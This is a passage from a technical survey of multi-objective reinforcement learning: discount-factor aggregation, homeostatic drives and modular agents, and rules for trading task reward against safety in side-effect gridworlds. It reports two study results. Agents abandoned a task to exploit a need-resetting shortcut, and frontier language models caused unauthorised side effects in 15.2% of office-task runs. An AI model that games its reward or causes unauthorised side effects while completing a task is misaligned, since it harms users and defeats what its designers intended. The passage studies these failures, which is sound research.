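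These are the last two totals in the table, 3.20 and 3.18, minus the 0.50 the agent earned from play on day one. With the new weights, the agent makes the same comparison on day two as on day one, so it has no reason to change its plan.

The reward for a day of play is now 0.5 on day one, 0.25 on day two and 0.125 on day three, although the state and the action are the same each time. The reward therefore depends on history. If the agent stores the current weights as part of its state, which adds one number per goal, the reward is Markovian again and the standard algorithms apply. The weights are also easier to maintain than the memory that maximin requires, because the agent can update them without measuring any reward.

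With fixed discount factors, the agent needs to track even less. A clock is enough, because the weights depend only on how many days have passed. Feinberg and Shwartz show in general that adding a step count to the state turns such a problem into a standard one. The earlier paper *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* showed that, without a clock, even the best randomised policy can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount. It also proved that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops depending on the clock after a certain time.

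Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, work this out for an agent that serves several people. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. An expansion would cost each of them $1 million once and raise their earnings to $6 million a year from then on. They receive identical payments, but Alice has a discount factor of 2/3 and Bob one of 1/3. Their valuations, in millions, are as follows:

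| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Wait one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Wait two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Wait three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand immediately and Bob never would, but the highest sum comes from waiting exactly two years before expanding. A plan without memory can't track how many years have passed, so the best deterministic plan of this kind is never to expand, which gives 13.50. Expanding with a fixed probability each year raises the expected sum to 13.67.

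Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether a memoryless plan can reach a given total is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. But finding the best plan with a counter takes only polynomial time, provided that no two discount factors are extremely close together. Their algorithm first finds the best plan for the most patient person, using the others' preferences only to break ties. It then calculates how long it is worth doing something else before settling into that plan.

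### What the first day decides

The hotel example also shows the repair's drawback, which is that the most patient goal always ends up with nearly all the weight. In Pitis's example, play has half of the weight on day one, 9% by day five and only 0.5% by day ten. A smaller difference in patience has the same effect more slowly. If the discount factors were 0.90 and 0.89, the less patient goal's weight relative to the other would halve in about 62 days.

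The weights also fall as time passes, regardless of how much reward each goal has received. Suppose a power cut prevents the agent from playing on day one, so it works instead. On day two, play is still worth only 0.25, compared with 0.27 for work, so the agent works forever and never plays. This is consistent with its preferences on day one, which don't call for making up a missed day of play. But a person who had planned one day off and missed it would probably want to take it later.

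It is unclear why the trade-off should depend on the day the agent was switched on. If someone had switched it on a week later, it would have played a week later. Whoever sets the weights at the start decides the trade-off permanently, even if the people the agent serves change their minds or leave. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024), which discusses Pitis's result as one about many stakeholders, also points out that a society's preferences may change.

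Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, give the best account of when this authority is justified. They had derived the same rule for changing weights seven years before Pitis, in reply to Jackson and Yariv. Their main point is that people confuse two properties:

- Time consistency: a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the group ranks possible futures in the same way on every date, whatever has happened before.

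The preferences of a single person with a constant discount factor are both consistent and invariant. If a group's members have different discount factors, and the group adds up their utilities with some weight on more than one member, its preferences can have either property but not both. Jackson and Yariv found consistency impossible because they had assumed invariance, though they did not state this assumption clearly. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) similarly criticises them for holding the weights constant.

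Millner and Heal illustrate the choice with twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares and leaves. Ten years later Ada has spent most of hers, while Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner who came back would see two sisters with equal claims and unequal savings, and would take money from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would find this unfair. A time-consistent planner would leave the money where it is, because the sisters' shares were settled on the day of the inheritance. The example has a natural starting date, and the same two people live with the results throughout.

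They contrast this with a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. In each period, the living citizens decide how much to extract, and they differ in how much they care about their descendants. The next generation will hold its own debate and has no particular reason to keep the weights its grandparents chose. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions better, though they do not claim that it makes the decisions right.

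By this test, the repair suits an agent that pursues one person's fixed goals on a definite project, but is much less suitable for one that will serve a changing group of people for decades.

The repair also leaves open the discount factor of the combined agent. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes no choice, so a designer could give the agent a combined discount factor of 0.9, keep the weight on work at 1 and multiply the weight on play by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, each day. On day two the agent would then compare 3.00 with 2.98 instead of 2.70 with 2.68, and would still start work. The two methods lead to the same choices as long as the list of goals stays the same. But if the designer adds a third goal with a weight of 1 on day ten, work will have a weight of 1 under this method and 0.39 under the original one, and the conditions do not determine which is right.

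### Historical discounting

Pitis also proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which gives up some dynamic consistency for the sake of fairness between generations. A very simple scheme is enough to show what such a trade involves. Each night, the agent applies the repair and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then moves them a quarter of the way back towards equality, as if newcomers with the original preferences had joined the group. The figures are the share of the total weight that goes to play:

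| Day | Equal weights every day | Repair | Repair, then a quarter of the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% | 39% |
| 3 | 50% | 24% | 32% |
| 5 | 50% | 9% | 26% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.5% | 23% |

The agent plays whenever this share is above 37.5%, because 0.5 times play's share is then greater than 0.3 times work's share. With equal weights it plays forever, and with the repair it plays once. Under the mixed scheme it plays on the first two days and then works.

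So this agent breaks its original plan, which on day one was to start work on day two. Measured from day one, the lapse lowers the total from 3.20 to 3.18, but play keeps more than a fifth of the weight indefinitely. If play were one day worth four times as much as work, this agent would play, whereas the repaired agent would soon ignore such an opportunity. A designer would still have to decide how far to move the weights back each night, because moving them too far would bring back the endless procrastination.

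### Which condition to give up

A critic who dislikes both the impossibility and the repair can reject one of the conditions, perhaps most naturally dynamic consistency. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) reports Hayashi's 2016 argument that dynamic consistency is not an obvious requirement for a group whose preferences ignore history. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) accepts that a group with mixed discount rates will be tempted to change its plans, and looks for a policy that the group would have no reason to abandon later. This approach is sensible when today's decision changes what is possible tomorrow, as when a group decides whether to stop a project. It doesn't help the work-and-play agent, whose days are independent, because playing every day is already such a policy.

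A group can settle on one discount factor if the Pareto condition is weakened. Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, replace the condition with a milder axiom, consensus Pareto, and show that the group can then choose its rate by a generalised form of median voting. A single discount factor makes the agent's choices consistent over time, but the result is still poor. Whatever the factor, an agent with equal weights prefers 0.5 to 0.3 every day and plays for ever, while one whose weights favour work strongly enough works for ever. No single discount factor makes it play once and then work. Hayashi has also proposed keeping the Pareto condition and modelling the planner as a person with a self-control problem, who is tempted to side with the majority whenever people disagree.

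The remaining candidate is expected-utility rationality. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers prizes that arrive on an uncertain date. Suppose a prize will arrive either today or in ten days, with equal probability, and a group has two members with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. The first member values this as much as a certain prize in 1.0 days, and the second as much as one in 3.7 days. If the group had to maximise expected discounted utility, respecting unanimous preferences would force it to adopt one member's preferences. But it can instead average the members' equivalent delays and treat the prize as arriving in about 2.4 days. Postponing every prize by a day adds one day to each member's delay and to the average, so the group's ranking stays stable over time. However, the method applies to a single prize with an uncertain date, and the work-and-play agent receives a reward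 every day.

There is some evidence about which condition real groups give up. Millner and Heal discuss a laboratory study by Jackson and Yariv in which subjects chose payments on behalf of a group with mixed discount factors. The subjects chose between 105 now and 160 one period later, and then between the same sums with both delayed by one more period. Almost all of them violated the rule that an equal delay should not change the choice, which Jackson and Yariv took as a sign of inconsistency. Millner and Heal object that the study cannot show whether the subjects would have stuck to a plan, because they never had the chance to revise one after time had passed.

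In a more informative study, Adams and colleagues (2014) examined household spending and rejected the hypothesis that families add up their members' wishes with constant weights and a common discount factor. They found considerable support for weights that change over time in the way the repair requires. Millner and Heal interpret this as a sign that families keep track of how much each member has enjoyed over the years.

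## Agents with several bodily needs

After Pitis's repair, the weight on play shrinks with time whether or not the agent has played. The urgency of a bodily need, by contrast, depends on how fully the animal has met it so far. An animal that goes without water gets thirstier, and once it has drunk enough, more water does it no good. Fixed weights on food and water would therefore describe the trade-off badly. Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives an artificial agent needs of this kind. It is named after homeostasis, the process by which living things keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

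### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed the theory to answer a question that reinforcement learning usually leaves to the designer, namely what should count as a reward. Their agent has N internal levels, h₁ to h_N, such as its stores of food and water. Each level has a set point hᵢ\*, which is its ideal value. The agent's drive is its distance from the set points:

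D(H) = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N\* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Take n = 4 and m = 2. With a single need, the drive is then the square of the distance from the set point. If the set point for food is 5, one more unit of food has these effects:

| Food level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
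|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The same food gives the hungriest agent seven times as much reward as it gives one that is nearly full, and eating beyond the set point is punished. The shape of the drive also makes the agent avoid risk. From a level of 1, two certain units of food give a reward of 12, while a coin toss between four units and none gives 16 or 0, an average of 8.

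When an agent has several needs, a strong drive to meet one reduces the reward for meeting the others. Suppose the agent is 3 units short of food. A unit of food earns 5 if the agent has enough water, but only about 1.9 if it is also 4 units short of water. Keramati and Gutkin count this in the theory's favour because real needs interfere with one another in a similar way. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

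The theory also explains why an animal stops seeking a reward. In one experiment, thirsty animals pecked a new key for water increasingly often, then gradually stopped. A simulated homeostatic agent shows the same rise and fall because it first learns that the key brings water and then approaches its set point. According to Keramati and Gutkin, ordinary reinforcement learning explains only the rise, while older theories of homeostasis explain only the fall.

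An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its levels as close to their set points as it can, provided that it discounts the future. To see why, write Dₜ for the drive at step t and add up the discounted rewards:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent can raise its return only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel, and the return is the starting drive minus the final one. An agent could then go hungry for most of its life without reducing its return, as long as it ate at the end.

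An agent rewarded for relieving its needs may also find ways to relieve them that do not serve their purpose. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharine, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a more direct shortcut with artificial agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents also had three growing needs, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. They solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the shortcut, but in only 2 of 80 when they had an action that reset all three needs to zero.

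The reward favoured reaching the goal, but the agents failed to learn this. As the sum above shows, total relief can never exceed the starting drive, which was 0.75. Metoyer calculated that in all 200 layouts sampled, some route to the goal earned more reward than any behaviour that missed it. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the shortcut was enough to restore success in every run.

### One network or one for each need

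Keramati and Gutkin combine all the needs into a scalar reward. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues ask whether an agent does better if it learns about each need separately.

Their agents lived in a grid with four resources, one concentrated around each corner. An agent started in the centre, saw only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it and could move in four directions. It had four internal levels, one for each resource. At every step, each level rose with the amount of its resource on the square the agent moved to, and fell by 0.004. The levels all started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. The resources never ran out, but an agent that stayed in one corner would slowly run short of the other three. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

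The single-network agent was a deep Q-network trained on the combined reward, with the exponents from the example above. The modular agent had four smaller networks, or modules, one per need. Each module received the same inputs as the single network, including all four internal levels, but was rewarded only for changes in its own level. The agent chose actions by adding up the modules' Q-values, as in the basic Hybrid Reward Architecture. It therefore shared that method's flaw, which is that each module values actions as if later actions would serve only its own need.

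Dulberg and colleagues measured how far the four levels were from their set points, added the distances together and averaged them over the second half of the agent's life. They ran three comparisons:

- **Exploration.** Both agents began by moving at random and reduced the share of random moves to 1%, over a period that ranged from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better the longer this period lasted. The modular agent hardly depended on it, and with a period of only 1 step it did as well as the best single networks or better.
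- **Time to reach stable levels.** With a period of 5,000 steps, the modular agent was the first to hold its levels steady. The single network overshot the set points and took longer to settle.
- **A sudden change.** At step 15,000, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had met, and left it there. In 50 runs of each agent, the modular one kept its other three levels stable on average, while the single network's levels were thrown off and did not clearly recover.

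In a journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the same four researchers tested more environments and varied the number of needs. Modular agents also coped better as needs were added.

### Why modules might explore unprompted

Exploration is harder when an agent has several needs. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has found water should keep using it but must also keep looking for food.

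Dulberg and colleagues think the modules lead one another to explore, even with hardly any random moves, because a move that exploits what one module has learned is exploration for the others. Suppose the agent has found water but not food. When it is thirsty, the water module's Q-values differ most between actions, so they determine where it goes. The other modules learn from every square it crosses, some of which may contain food. Once the water level passes its set point, staying put gives the water module a negative reward, and another module can take over.

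This is plausible, but changing needs cannot be the whole explanation. The single network's reward also turns negative when a level gets too high, so that network is also pushed to move on. Metoyer's agents, which each had one policy network and one combined reward, give some further evidence. Their needs did not improve exploration once Metoyer accounted for the reward they also received for useful steps such as picking up the key. If the effect is real, it probably depends on having separate learners that disagree. The 2022 paper offers this only as a hypothesis, but the journal version reports supporting analysis and attributes the modular agent's robustness partly to exploration and partly to more efficient representations.

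### Was the single network just harder to train?

Dulberg and colleagues took some care to ensure that the single network did not lose to the modular agent merely because it was badly tuned. They first checked that it could reach a range of set points, then searched for the settings that suited it best and gave the same settings to the modular agent. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. If anything, these choices should have favoured the single network.

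The best discount factor for the single network was 0.5, an effective horizon of only two steps, so both agents were very short-sighted. The modular agent might do worse, however, in a task that needs long plans, where the flaw in adding up separate Q-values matters more.

A more serious problem is that the two agents did not have the same reward. Each module's drive is a squared distance from a set point, and the modular agent in effect adds these drives up. The single network's drive is the square root of the sum of fourth powers, which gives much more weight to the worst need. If one level is 4 units from its set point and another is 2, a small reduction in the first gap gives the single network eight times as much reward as the same reduction in the second, but gives the modular agent only twice as much.

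This difference could explain much of the result after the sudden change. A level fixed at 20 is 15 units too high and contributes 225 to the single network's drive, whatever the agent does. If another level is 1 unit too low and the rest are at their set points, correcting it would normally earn the single network a reward of 1, but with the fourth level fixed it earns only about 0.002. The module for that need would still earn 1. The unfamiliar input probably disturbed the single network first, and the tiny rewards would then have made it hard for the network to relearn. A single network trained on the plain sum of the four modules' rewards would have separated the effect of the reward from the effect of the modules, but the 2022 paper does not include one.

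Single networks have also learned to manage several needs. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, trained one agent to balance two resources with set points of 1 and 2. At first its resource levels fell below zero, but it learned to walk straight from one resource to the other. About 30% of its actions were exploratory, so the experiment did not show that a single learner can do without deliberate exploration. Yoshida and colleagues list single-network agents that learned from images, controlled continuous movements and ran on real robots.

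Some experiments outside homeostasis suggest that tuning does not fully explain the advantage of modules. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, agents without modules generalised worse than modular ones, even with ten times as much training. But that task tested how agents combine observations with predictions, not how they balance goals.

*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) compares controllers of similar size on a task where a simulated animal must balance finding food against avoiding obstacles and a predator. All the controllers learned from the same scalar reward, so unequal rewards could not bias the comparison. The modular controller had separate parts for avoiding, approaching, exploring and keeping steady, and a learned arbiter to weight their outputs.

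| Controller | Average return, six runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | −2,799 | 964 |
| Single network with memory | −3,778 | 628 |
| Single network without memory | −4,728 | 772 |

The network without memory was hard to train, since its updates were so large that the algorithm had to limit 97% of them. The network with memory trained as smoothly as the modular controller but still scored lower. This suggests that unstable training alone doesn't explain the results, but the evidence is weak. The gap of 979 is only about twice its standard error, and all three controllers did badly. Reaching food added 10 to the score and each step close to the predator subtracted at least 25, so even the best controller must have spent a lot of time in danger.

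Together, the experiments make it likely that separate modules help an agent learn to balance needs, at least in small worlds. They do not show how much of the benefit in Dulberg's study came from the modules rather than the change of reward.

### Urgency and inner conflict

A scalar reward can represent changing urgency as long as the agent's state includes its internal levels. The single network was at a disadvantage because, as in Ms. Pac-Man, it had to learn about every combination of these levels. With ten levels for each of four needs, there are 10,000 combinations. Each module's reward depends on only one of the four levels, although in this study each module still had to learn which of its inputs to ignore.

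Keeping the rewards separate also stops one need from dominating the others. This helps when the agent cannot meet that need, as was the case after step 15,000. It would hurt if the need were urgent and the agent could do something about it, because a combined reward would direct more effort to it. Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the simple sum with another learning agent that reweights the modules as conditions change.

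Psychodynamic theories, which go back to Freud, have long described the mind as a set of conflicting parts. Dulberg and colleagues also propose that modular reinforcement learning could give such theories a mathematical basis, or replace parts of them. In the journal version, they add that the benefits of modularity may explain why people have so often been described as having "multiple selves".

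The simulations show at most that such a design can be useful. Conflict arises in them because the researchers built separate modules into the agent, and nobody compared the agents' behaviour with people's. The simulations also don't settle whether the brain values everything in a common currency, which Dulberg and colleagues think is unclear. Their own agent uses one, since adding up Q-values makes sense only if a unit of value from the food module is worth the same as a unit from the water module. Evidence about people has to come from experiments on how they choose between goals.

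## Task against safety: thresholds and loss-averse combination

Deciding how much progress on a task is worth one broken object is harder than putting food and water on one scale of value. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues gave an agent one reward for its task and another for leaving its surroundings undisturbed, and combined them with non-linear rules (*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, 2021). Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas compared one of those rules, a threshold for safety, with smooth curves that weigh losses more heavily than gains (*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, 2022).

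### Four small worlds with a hidden score

In each test world, the agent moves around a small grid and receives two rewards. The task reward is −1 per step plus a bonus for success, which is 25 for each of two bottles or 50 for reaching a goal. The safety reward is −1 when the agent leaves a bottle on the ground, moves a box out of place or opens a door, and +1 when it undoes the change. The total safety reward for a run therefore reflects only the disturbance that remains at the end.

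The researchers judge the agent by a third number, a performance score that the agent never receives. This score is the task reward minus large penalties for lasting damage. The setup therefore simulates a case where the designer wrote an incomplete reward.

- **Breakable bottles.** The agent carries two bottles along a corridor of five squares. It can take them one at a time or both at once. With both, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of the three middle squares, or about 27% per trip. A dropped bottle breaks, which costs 50 points.
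- **Unbreakable bottles.** The corridor is the same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle, and only bottles still on the ground at the end cost 50.
- **Doors.** The agent can walk round a corridor in ten moves, go through two doors in six moves and leave them open, or close them behind it for a total of eight. Each open door costs 10.
- **Sokoban.** A box blocks the way, as in the puzzle game of that name. The agent can quickly push it into a corner, where it will be stuck, or spend longer pushing it somewhere it can be moved from again. Each wall that the box touches at the end costs 25.

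Harm here is crudely defined as a change from the starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that penalties for side effects can create bad incentives, such as a reason to stop other agents from making irreversible changes. They traced the problem to the choice of baseline state and the choice of how to measure deviation from it. The test worlds avoid this problem because no other agents act in them. A later review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), found that such penalties are promising for some side effects but still have important unsolved problems.

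Current AI agents can also do damage while completing a task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks. The models caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal. A score based only on task completion would have counted the runs in that 12.8% as successes.

### A threshold for safety

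Plain lexicographic ordering with safety on top would consider the task only when two options were exactly equally safe. A thresholded rule makes such ties common by treating all safety above a set level τ as equal. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition, which for two goals amounts to this:

1. Replace each option's safety score S with min(S, τ).
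2. Choose the option with the higher result.
3. If the results are equal, choose the option with the higher task score.

With more goals, the designer ranks them and sets a threshold for each one except the last.

Suppose a fast plan scores 10 on the task and −4 on safety, while a careful plan scores 3 on the task and 1 on safety. With τ = 0, the safety scores become −4 and 0, so the agent chooses the careful plan. If a third plan scored 8 on the task and 0.5 on safety, the agent would choose it instead, because the careful plan's extra half point of safety no longer counts.

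Some versions of the rule use a slack instead of a fixed threshold. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller with a threshold wants to arrive within 30 minutes, whereas a traveller with a slack accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest. A slack is easier to set when nobody knows what is achievable, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

### Curves that penalise losses

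Smith and colleagues pass every goal's score x through a curve f and add the results:

U = f(task) + f(safety)

Their main proposal is split-function exp-log loss aversion, or SFELLA, which joins two curves at zero:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x ≤ 0

Near zero, the curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, so small gains and losses combine almost as they would in a plain sum. Further out, the curve shrinks gains and magnifies losses. A gain of 1 becomes 0.69 and a gain of 10 only 2.40, while a loss of 1 becomes a loss of 1.72 and a loss of 4 becomes a loss of 53.60. Smith and colleagues call this a soft maximin rule because a very bad score on one goal dominates the total, as in maximin, but the other goals still count.

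They also tried three relatives of this curve:

- **Exponential:** f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for all x, so no gain can be worth more than 1.
- **Linear-exponential:** f(x) = x + 1 − e^(−x), so large gains keep nearly their full value.
- **Squared error:** the task score stays as it is and the safety score becomes −x², which assumes that safety is never above zero.

The two plans score as follows:

| Rule | Fast plan (10, −4) | Careful plan (3, 1) | Choice |
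|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 − 4 = 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Fast |
| Threshold at 0 | Below the threshold | Meets the threshold | Careful |
| SFELLA | 2.40 − 53.60 = −51.20 | 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08 | Careful |
| Exponential | 1.00 − 53.60 = −52.60 | 0.95 + 0.63 = 1.58 | Careful |
| Linear-exponential | 11.00 − 57.60 = −46.60 | 3.95 + 1.63 = 5.58 | Careful |

Only the plain sum selects the fast plan. (The squared-error rule gives the fast plan −6, but it can't score the careful plan, whose safety is above zero.)

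The threshold rule and SFELLA treat small losses differently. If the fast plan scored −0.5 on safety instead of −4, the threshold rule would still reject it whatever its task score, while SFELLA would accept it if its task score were above about 14.3. With the original loss of 4, the task score would have to be about 10²⁴, so for large losses SFELLA is in practice almost as strict as the threshold rule.

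The logarithm keeps the agent seeking gains. Smith and colleagues tested this in a different environment, where an agent had to balance food and water and could also collect unlimited gold. An agent with an exponential curve spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, compared with 258 for an agent with SFELLA. As the researchers raised the value of gold, the exponential agent eventually visited it less often, because it soon reached the point where more gold added almost no value.

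### Learning speed and final performance

In the four side-effect worlds, each agent learned for 5,000 runs and then faced 100 test runs, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The agents stored their values in tables and differed only in how they combined the two rewards. The figures are average performance scores:

| World | Plain sum, learning | Threshold, learning | SFELLA, learning | Plain sum, final | Threshold, final | SFELLA, final |
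|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8 | 27.1 | 28.0 | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | −0.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −15.0 | 10.8 | −10.3 | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 |

The plain sum ended with damaging behaviour in three worlds. In Sokoban, for instance, pushing the box into the corner earned 46 on the task but incurred a hidden penalty of 50. The threshold rule found the best known behaviour in every world, so SFELLA could improve on it only by learning faster.

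It did so most clearly with breakable bottles. In some repetitions, the threshold agent's task score stopped improving around run 2,000 and caught up only around run 4,000. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the agent's exploratory moves, which made every way of finishing look too dangerous, so the agent stopped trying to finish until it was exploring less. An agent with SFELLA always gives the task some weight. This matters if an agent has to learn in the real world, where the bottles it drops really break.

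To test whether smoothness was the reason, the researchers rounded the scores before applying the curve. With breakable bottles, rounding the safety score to the nearest whole number cut the average score during learning from 6.6 to 4.1. Rounding the task score to the nearest 100 cut the average to −40.4, but this is a weak test because a whole run earns less than 50, so the rounding erases almost all of the task score. With unbreakable bottles, rounding the safety score slightly improved the average.

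SFELLA's other advantages were small, about half a point with the doors and about one point with unbreakable bottles. The plain sum did even better than SFELLA with unbreakable bottles, because dropping a bottle does little harm if the agent can pick it up.

SFELLA failed in Sokoban, where its final average of 4.36 is exactly what would result if 19 agents learned the safe route and 81 jammed the box into the corner. Smith and colleagues suggest that this world may require an agent to get safety right before it pursues the task, which is how the threshold rule works. Over the four worlds, SFELLA averaged 7.2 during learning, compared with 10.9 for the threshold rule, although they describe SFELLA as the best performer across the widest range of settings. On this evidence, anyone who cares more about avoiding a bad failure than about learning quickly would choose the threshold rule.

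The related functions did worse overall. The exponential curve beat the threshold rule with breakable bottles but scored −9.3 with the doors. The squared-error rule did about as badly as the plain sum because it squares the safety reward and subtracts the result. In these worlds, the safety reward is positive when the agent repairs something, so the rule penalises repairs as if they were harm.

### What happens when the units change

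The results of the curves depend on the units of each score. Suppose someone measures safety in units ten times as large, so that the fast plan scores −0.4 and the careful plan 0.1. SFELLA now gives the fast plan 2.40 − 0.49 = 1.91 and the careful plan 1.39 + 0.10 = 1.48, so the agent chooses the fast plan, even though the plans themselves haven't changed. A threshold at zero gives the same answer in any units, but any other threshold has to be converted to the new units.

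An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2021), makes this dependence explicit by writing the curve as f(cx), with a scaling factor c for each goal. The experiments used c = 1 for every goal. A designer using the curves in practice would have to choose these factors, which is much like choosing weights.

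Smith and colleagues tested the effect by multiplying one of the two rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. These are some of the final scores:

| World | Plain sum, task × 100 | Threshold, task × 100 | SFELLA, task × 100 | Plain sum, safety × 0.1 | Threshold, safety × 0.1 | SFELLA, safety × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 16.3 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
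| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 40.0 | 3.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

The threshold agent handled larger task rewards because it never adds them to the safety reward. SFELLA mostly handled them too, since its logarithm turns a hundredfold increase into an extra 4.6 at most. But when the safety reward was scaled down to a tenth, the threshold agent started taking the damaging shortcuts in three worlds. The threshold probably wasn't rescaled, so the same damage now produced a penalty small enough to stay within it. SFELLA still closed the doors, though it did no better in Sokoban.

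Score differences of ten points in the test with breakable bottles may be due to chance. An agent that maximises a plain sum of the task and safety rewards should behave identically whether the task reward is multiplied by 100 or the safety reward by 0.01, because the balance between them is the same. Yet it scored 16.3 in one case and 26.4 in the other.

During learning, SFELLA was significantly ahead of the threshold rule in ten of the 16 settings with a rescaled task reward and behind in five. With a rescaled safety reward, it was ahead in six of 16 (the paper's text counts five) and behind in two. Smith and colleagues had expected the curves to be at their best when scales changed, but concluded that the results did not support this.

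### Errors near a threshold

A common objection to thresholds is that somebody has to choose them, perhaps for dozens of goals and before anyone knows what is achievable. This is less of a problem where a limit already exists, such as a legal maximum dose of a toxin. Somebody also has to choose a zero point for the curves, because they treat scores just above zero very differently from scores far below it.

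Thresholds are also sensitive to small errors. Agents that learn Q-values tend to overestimate them. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) tested how such errors affect different combination rules. They took a version of the submarine task with ten Pareto-optimal plans, added errors to the true values of time and treasure, and made 1,000 choices under each rule with randomly drawn weights or thresholds. When every plan's values were too high by the same amount, the weighted sum always gave the right choice, because the order of the totals did not change. The thresholded rule gave many wrong choices even with very small errors, and was almost always wrong with the largest. The Chebyshev rule fell in between.

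In one example from Vamplew and colleagues, a submarine had to return within 13 steps. A plan that took 14 steps and earned 18.5 in treasure should have ranked eighth. With an error of 2.5 on both scores, the plan seemed to take 11.5 steps and ranked first. An agent that slightly overestimates safety could accept a harmful plan in the same way. A designer can allow for this by setting a stricter threshold than necessary, though the agent will then do somewhat worse at the task. Vamplew and colleagues did not test SFELLA, but a curve without a jump should be less prone to such sudden changes in ranking.

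A limit on harm can also fail if harm builds up over a run, because Q-values cover only future rewards. An agent allowed up to 3 units of harm could do 3 units and then act as if it were allowed 3 more. To avoid this, the agent needs a record of its past rewards, as in the earlier maximin example. The side-effect worlds largely avoid the problem because the agent's surroundings already show what it has disturbed.

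Tercan and Prabhu found another failure, in a maze where reaching the exit ranks above avoiding bad squares. Suppose the exit gives a reward of 1, the threshold is 1 and γ is 0.9. Two moves from the exit, even the best action is worth only 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the agent heads for the exit and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every action that leaves the exit reachable is worth 1, so the agent has no reason ever to go to the exit.

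Their remedy adjusts the policy directly instead of learning Q-values. Each step improves the most important goal that is still below its threshold, and its direction is changed to avoid harming the goals ranked above that one. This resembles GCR-PPO, but with a full ranking of goals and an adjustable safety margin. The method solves problems that thresholded Q-learning can't, but not yet reliably. In a maze where avoiding bad squares came first, seven of ten training attempts produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When reaching the exit came first, only four of ten did.

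### Rare disasters and average scores

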